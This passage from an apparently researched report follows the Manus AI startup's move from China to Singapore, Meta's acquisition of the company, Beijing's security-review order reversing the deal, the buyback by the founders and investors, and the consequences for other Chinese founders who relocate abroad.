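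The Project names none of the enthusiasts. In July, Shen Meng had made the best case for leaving, based on access to models rather than on selling the company. Later reporting supports his argument. The Wire China noted in January 2026 that Anthropic was still supplying Manus, although Anthropic restricts sales to Chinese companies wherever they are located.

Some critics saw a loss to the country. Several of them spoke in April 2026, after Beijing had ordered the purchase reversed, and Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* collects their views. Yuyuantantian, an account affiliated with CCTV, argued that Manus had grown on domestic resources, recast itself as Singaporean because of American pressure and then tried to sell itself to foreign capital. Xu Shan, of a state research institute for information technology, pointed out that the entire core technical team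 was being absorbed into a multinational. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the Ministry of Commerce, was more worried that other companies would follow. He told CCTV that if nobody stopped such deals, more companies might put their own commercial interests ahead of national development.

All three were defending a decision the government had already taken, so they are better evidence of the official argument than of Chinese public opinion. Geopolitechs reports that many people following the case online considered the intervention justified, and that some were pleased to see the deal collapse, but it gives no figures.

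Yuyuantantian was milder on the original charge of running away than some critics had been in July 2025. It said in its headline that blocking the purchase was not meant to stop AI companies from going global, and in the commentary that the state had never prohibited investment abroad. By that reasoning, moving to Singapore was tolerable in itself and became a serious offence only when the founders sold the whole company to a large American company.

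Semafor's opinion column *What China's biggest entrepreneurs don't get* suggests that officials took a harsher view, holding the dismissals and the closure of the Chinese websites against Xiao as well as the sale. It says that Beijing expects start-ups to belong to "Team China" and that the state runs almost all the country's top venture funds. The point about venture funds doesn't fit Manus well, since its early backers included ZhenFund, Tencent and HSG.

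By autumn 2026, with Manus independent again, some writers had stopped treating departure as a matter of loyalty. In Huxiu's October essay, a writer using the name Xiutai describes Xiao and Ji as good at leaving. Xiao, for example, had moved his business away from unofficial WeChat add-ons before WeChat shut down the biggest of them. Xiutai worries about the business instead, arguing that after raising more than $500 million, the founders have to stay and build something that lasts.

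Lin Pingying, a columnist in Singapore, used a different idiom for the company's escape in Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). The headline says Manus slipped away like a golden cicada shedding its shell, which means escaping danger by leaving something empty behind. The column reports that Manus has kept its Singapore base, is recruiting product and research staff in Beijing and has announced that it is developing a product for the Chinese market. This return is poor evidence that the founders weren't running away in July 2025, because it came only after Chinese authorities had forced the sale to be undone and Chinese investors had put in new money.

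## Did moving to Singapore put Manus beyond Beijing's reach?

About a week after the July 2025 layoffs, a Bloomberg column reprinted in The Star contrasted the excitement about Chinese AI that had made Manus famous with the company's efforts to cut every tie to the mainland. Its headline called this "de-China" playbook a trap. Nine months later, although Manus had been running from Singapore for most of a year, Beijing ordered the reversal of Meta's purchase of the company, and Meta complied. The founders lost the sale and, reportedly, their freedom to travel. The company fared better than "trap" implies, raising more than $500 million in October 2026 at a reported valuation of twice what Meta had paid.

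### Meta's purchase

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price. The Wall Street Journal put it at more than $2 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), and Axios suggested the deal could be worth $2.5 billion. Xiao Hong said the sale would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made".

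Besides winding down the Chinese operations, Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain. This would have reassured the American politicians who had objected to Benchmark's investment. From Beijing's perspective, it also meant that Tencent and the other Chinese backers were handing their whole stake in a celebrated Chinese-made product to an American company.

O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says the purchase closed in December, though some later accounts call it "proposed". The companies had therefore finished the deal before any Chinese regulator ruled on it.

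### Beijing's response, January to April 2026

On 8 January, He Yadong, the spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, said the ministry would work with other agencies to assess whether the purchase complied with rules on technology trade and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). Chambers, citing the ministry's record of the briefing, adds that the assessment would also cover export controls, data transfers and cross-border mergers. The ministry did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. People familiar with the review told reporters that it also covered national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Reviews Meta’s $2 Billion Deal to Buy AI Startup Manus* (2026). MERICS, a Berlin think tank, interpreted the review in its *China Essentials* (2026) briefing as a sign that officials feared an exodus of AI technology.

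In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji Yichao to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The Financial Times reported this, citing three anonymous sources, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

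In the Wall Street Journal's milder version, which Chambers cites, officials advised two executives not to leave China for the time being but did not formally ban them from leaving. The Commerce Ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Few people would ignore such advice from an agency investigating them, so the lack of a formal ban probably meant little to Xiao and Ji at the time. It matters more for working out when the restriction ended, since officials can drop informal advice without announcing it.

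On 27 April, the NDRC office that runs security reviews of foreign investment prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to the English version of the notice, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The official notice, titled "Security Review Decision on the Foreign Acquisition of the Manus Project", named neither Meta nor Butterfly Effect and gave no reasons. Commentators who write that Beijing "cited" national security are inferring that reason from the type of review.

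Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution. Meta did not fight the order, which Chinese law did not allow it to appeal.

### How could Chinese law apply to a Singapore company?

China's current security review rules, in effect since 2021, require foreign investors to file before taking control of a business in certain sensitive fields, including "key technologies" and important internet services. According to Zhou (2026) in *The Meta-Manus deal*, control includes owning more than half the shares or having material influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Meta's purchase would easily meet that definition.

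The rules cover investment in China, but on paper an American company was buying a Singaporean one. The Foreign Investment Law applies to investment made "directly or indirectly", and Chambers reconstructs how officials may have applied those words to Manus. Engineers in China did the early research, the same team then took the technology to Singapore, and the sale would have put all of it under American control. On this reading, the regulator treated the whole history as one "project" that began in China. The wording of the notice is consistent with this, but officials have not explained which companies, people or technology belonged to the project.

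They may not have needed such a broad theory. If Meta bought the Cayman parent, it also indirectly acquired Red Butterfly, the research company in Beijing. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes the target as the Singapore company alone, which would not have included Red Butterfly. But Meta's promise to wind down the Chinese operations suggests it was taking over the wider group.

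The other laws that the Commerce Ministry mentioned remained in the background:

| Rules | How they could apply to Manus | Public outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | A foreign buyer took indirect control of sensitive technology or internet services rooted in China | Purchase prohibited and reversal ordered |
| Technology export controls | The company moved restricted technology abroad without permission | No finding |
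| Data transfer rules | Personal or "important" data left China without the required checks | No finding |
| Outbound investment rules | A Chinese company put money, shares or technology into the Singapore company without completing the required procedures | No finding |

Export controls are a separate issue from the security review. If the team took restricted technology out of China, it probably did so when the engineers moved in mid-2025. The move itself could then have been an offence, regardless of who later bought the company.

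There is little evidence of such an offence. Withers thinks officials probably classed Manus's reasoning engine under a restricted entry for technology that makes personalised recommendations from data, but planning and carrying out a user's task is not obviously the same as making recommendations. Chambers considers another entry, covering speech technology and AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages, and concludes that public information does not show whether Manus falls under it.

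The data argument has a similar weakness. Zhou believes the authorities worried about large amounts of data connected to China, but Manus kept its users' data abroad and had not served the mainland market. The Chinese version of Monica is a more likely source of such data.

### Was this the first such veto?

The prohibition was the first that China made public under the 2021 rules, according to Withers. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, says only that it was "likely" the first publicly reported prohibition in the AI sector. Parties can change or withdraw a deal during a review, so some may have abandoned earlier deals without a public announcement.

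Before 2021, China had stopped foreign takeovers by other means. Zhou mentions Coca-Cola's bid for the juice maker Huiyuan, which the Commerce Ministry rejected under competition law in 2009, and the private equity firm Carlyle's failed attempt to buy into the machinery maker Xugong.

The lack of public vetoes helps explain why Meta might have gone ahead without filing. Withers says most foreign investors and their advisers saw little benefit in filing, because the rules set no specific penalty for failing to do so. At worst, the regulator could order the parties to undo the deal. That may have seemed a remote risk until the regulator ordered it for Manus, which Meta had already absorbed.

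### How Meta gave the company back

The day after the order, it was unclear how anyone could reverse the deal. Gordon (2026) pointed out in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and that, according to Bloomberg, Tencent and HSG had already received their money.

The companies separated their systems first. From the beginning of June, Meta blocked Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, adds that the two stopped sharing data and that Meta barred its employees from using Manus at work.

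Customers felt the effects in August. Manus said in *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published on 11 August, that it would soon be independent again and would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase. Those users had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to back up their work. They then lost access for two days and could restore their files from 25 August. Other users did not have to do anything. The company blamed "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" but did not name them or explain how it had chosen the affected accounts. Since users could restore their files, the aim was apparently to delete records from Meta's period of ownership.

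Manus was independent again by the start of September, as TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported. It is harder to judge how completely the two companies undid the merger, because returning shares does not erase what Meta's engineers learned from working with Manus. The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (2026) noted in August that neither company had said what stayed behind at Meta.

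### Who owns Manus now, and where is it based?

Manus's founders and investors bought the company from Meta, according to Stenlund's *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* (2026). The best description of their plan is the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* (2026), from mid-August. It reported that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and Manus's managers intended to pay at least $2 billion, Meta's own valuation of the company. Tencent might become the largest shareholder but would not have control. The final price and shareholdings are not public.

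On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two investment firms with long records in China, led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined as existing investors, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The description of those three as existing investors supports the buyback story, since Meta had said no Chinese owners would remain after its purchase. Benchmark is not among the named investors, and it is unclear whether it still holds a stake.

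The $4 billion valuation is less certain than the amount raised. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) traces it to a September Bloomberg report about what investors expected. The company did not disclose a valuation or its plans for the money, according to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026).

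If the figure is right, the company's price doubled in ten months while its sales grew much faster. AsiaOne, citing The Information, puts annualised revenue at about $500 million in June, up from $100 million when Meta bought the company. Meta therefore paid roughly 20 times annualised revenue, and the October investors about eight times. The lower multiple could reflect the trouble with Beijing, stronger competition among AI agents, or a generous price from Meta.

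Manus has kept its Singapore headquarters but is recruiting in China again. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026) says the company plans to hire both in China and abroad. Yu (2026), in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, treats the new funding as a homecoming. Ownership has largely returned to China, but the managers are still based abroad.

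Whether Xiao and Ji can travel freely is uncertain. In August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the restrictions and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. The plan to undo the sale still needed final approval from regulators led by the NDRC, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Manus's return to independence suggests that the regulators approved the plan, but no one seems to have publicly confirmed that the founders have left China.

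A Hong Kong listing is possible but not close. The Information reported in June that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could be a step toward a listing. A source told Reuters in October that the company would not begin the listing process before 2027, according to AsiaOne.

A Chinese entity would help because regulators have turned against "red chip" listings, in which a business rooted in China goes public through an offshore parent. Withers reports that only one such company obtained Chinese clearance to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 over a similar period in 2025. Butterfly Effect could now find it harder to list because of the Cayman and Singapore structure that made its sale to Meta easier.

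### Does the Singapore route still work?

Critics use the term "Singapore washing" for moving a Chinese-founded company to Singapore so that people stop treating it as Chinese. The Next Web concludes from the Manus case that the workaround failed, because the regulator still decides who ends up owning the technology. Zhou expects the same result wherever a business remains "in substance" a Chinese strategic asset. He thinks officials will look at where the technology was developed and who the key staff are, and give little weight to the parent company's address.

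This reasoning is convincing for companies like Manus, which had its engineers in Beijing and Wuhan until a few months before the sale, but it is less clear how far it extends. Chambers acknowledges that nobody can say in advance how much connection to China is enough for the regulator to intervene. A founder who hires the first engineers in Singapore would give the regulator much weaker grounds, and Gordon suggests that founders may now set up overseas from the start.

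The buyer probably matters too. Zhou considers the risk greatest when it is a large American company. The rules cover all foreign investors, though, so a European or Japanese buyer would have better odds but would not be exempt. A company that moves to find customers or raise money, with no plan to sell itself, may never trigger such a review. Manus operated from Singapore for about seven months before the sale without any known Chinese action against it. The Lowy Institute's *Has Singapore made itself indispensable as a gateway for Chinese AI?* describes the city as a bridge between Chinese companies that need Western capital and American companies that want Chinese talent, but says this role tests the patience of both governments.

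The type of business may also matter. Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, contrasts AI start-ups with the shopping platforms Shein and Temu, which have headquarters abroad but depend on Chinese suppliers. Beijing wants to keep an AI company's research capacity, much of which leaves with the staff.

Another argument that Singapore offers some protection is that Beijing enforced its order through people and companies within its reach. It has no authority over Singapore's company register and could not itself have transferred Meta's shares to anyone else. Chambers similarly argues that China's power over matters inside the country gave it influence over a sale abroad. Xiao and Ji were living in Singapore when the NDRC summoned them, and officials could stop them from leaving China only because they went to Beijing. Tencent and the other Chinese backers also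 had strong reason to cooperate.

The move offered some protection, but only to people willing to stay out of China and give up their interests there. Few founders with families, former colleagues and investors in the country could do that easily. Keeping Manus would have made little sense for Meta while Manus's chief executive and chief scientist were stuck in China.

### How other founders and investors reacted

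Much of the evidence of a chilling effect predates the April order, so it reflects the whole pressure campaign that began in January. RSIS reports that Beijing warned AI founders in March against transferring talent abroad, and that MicoMind, another Chinese AI start-up, then distanced itself from American businesses. Shortly before the order, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering a rule requiring Chinese AI companies to seek approval before taking American money. According to Gordon, two prominent developers, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, had already received warnings.

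Investors are adjusting their contracts and company structures. Withers says that some start-ups hoping to list in Hong Kong have asked their venture capital backers whether to simplify their offshore holdings. Deal documents that allow for several kinds of listing began to appear in 2025, before the Manus dispute, so they are more a response to tighter listing rules.

Others expect the pressure to backfire. Andy Browne, Semafor's China editor, predicted in May that after what happened to Xiao, at least some founders would head "for the exits". He named none, and such departures would be hard to count because a founder who sets up in Singapore before hiring anyone in Beijing never has to announce a move.
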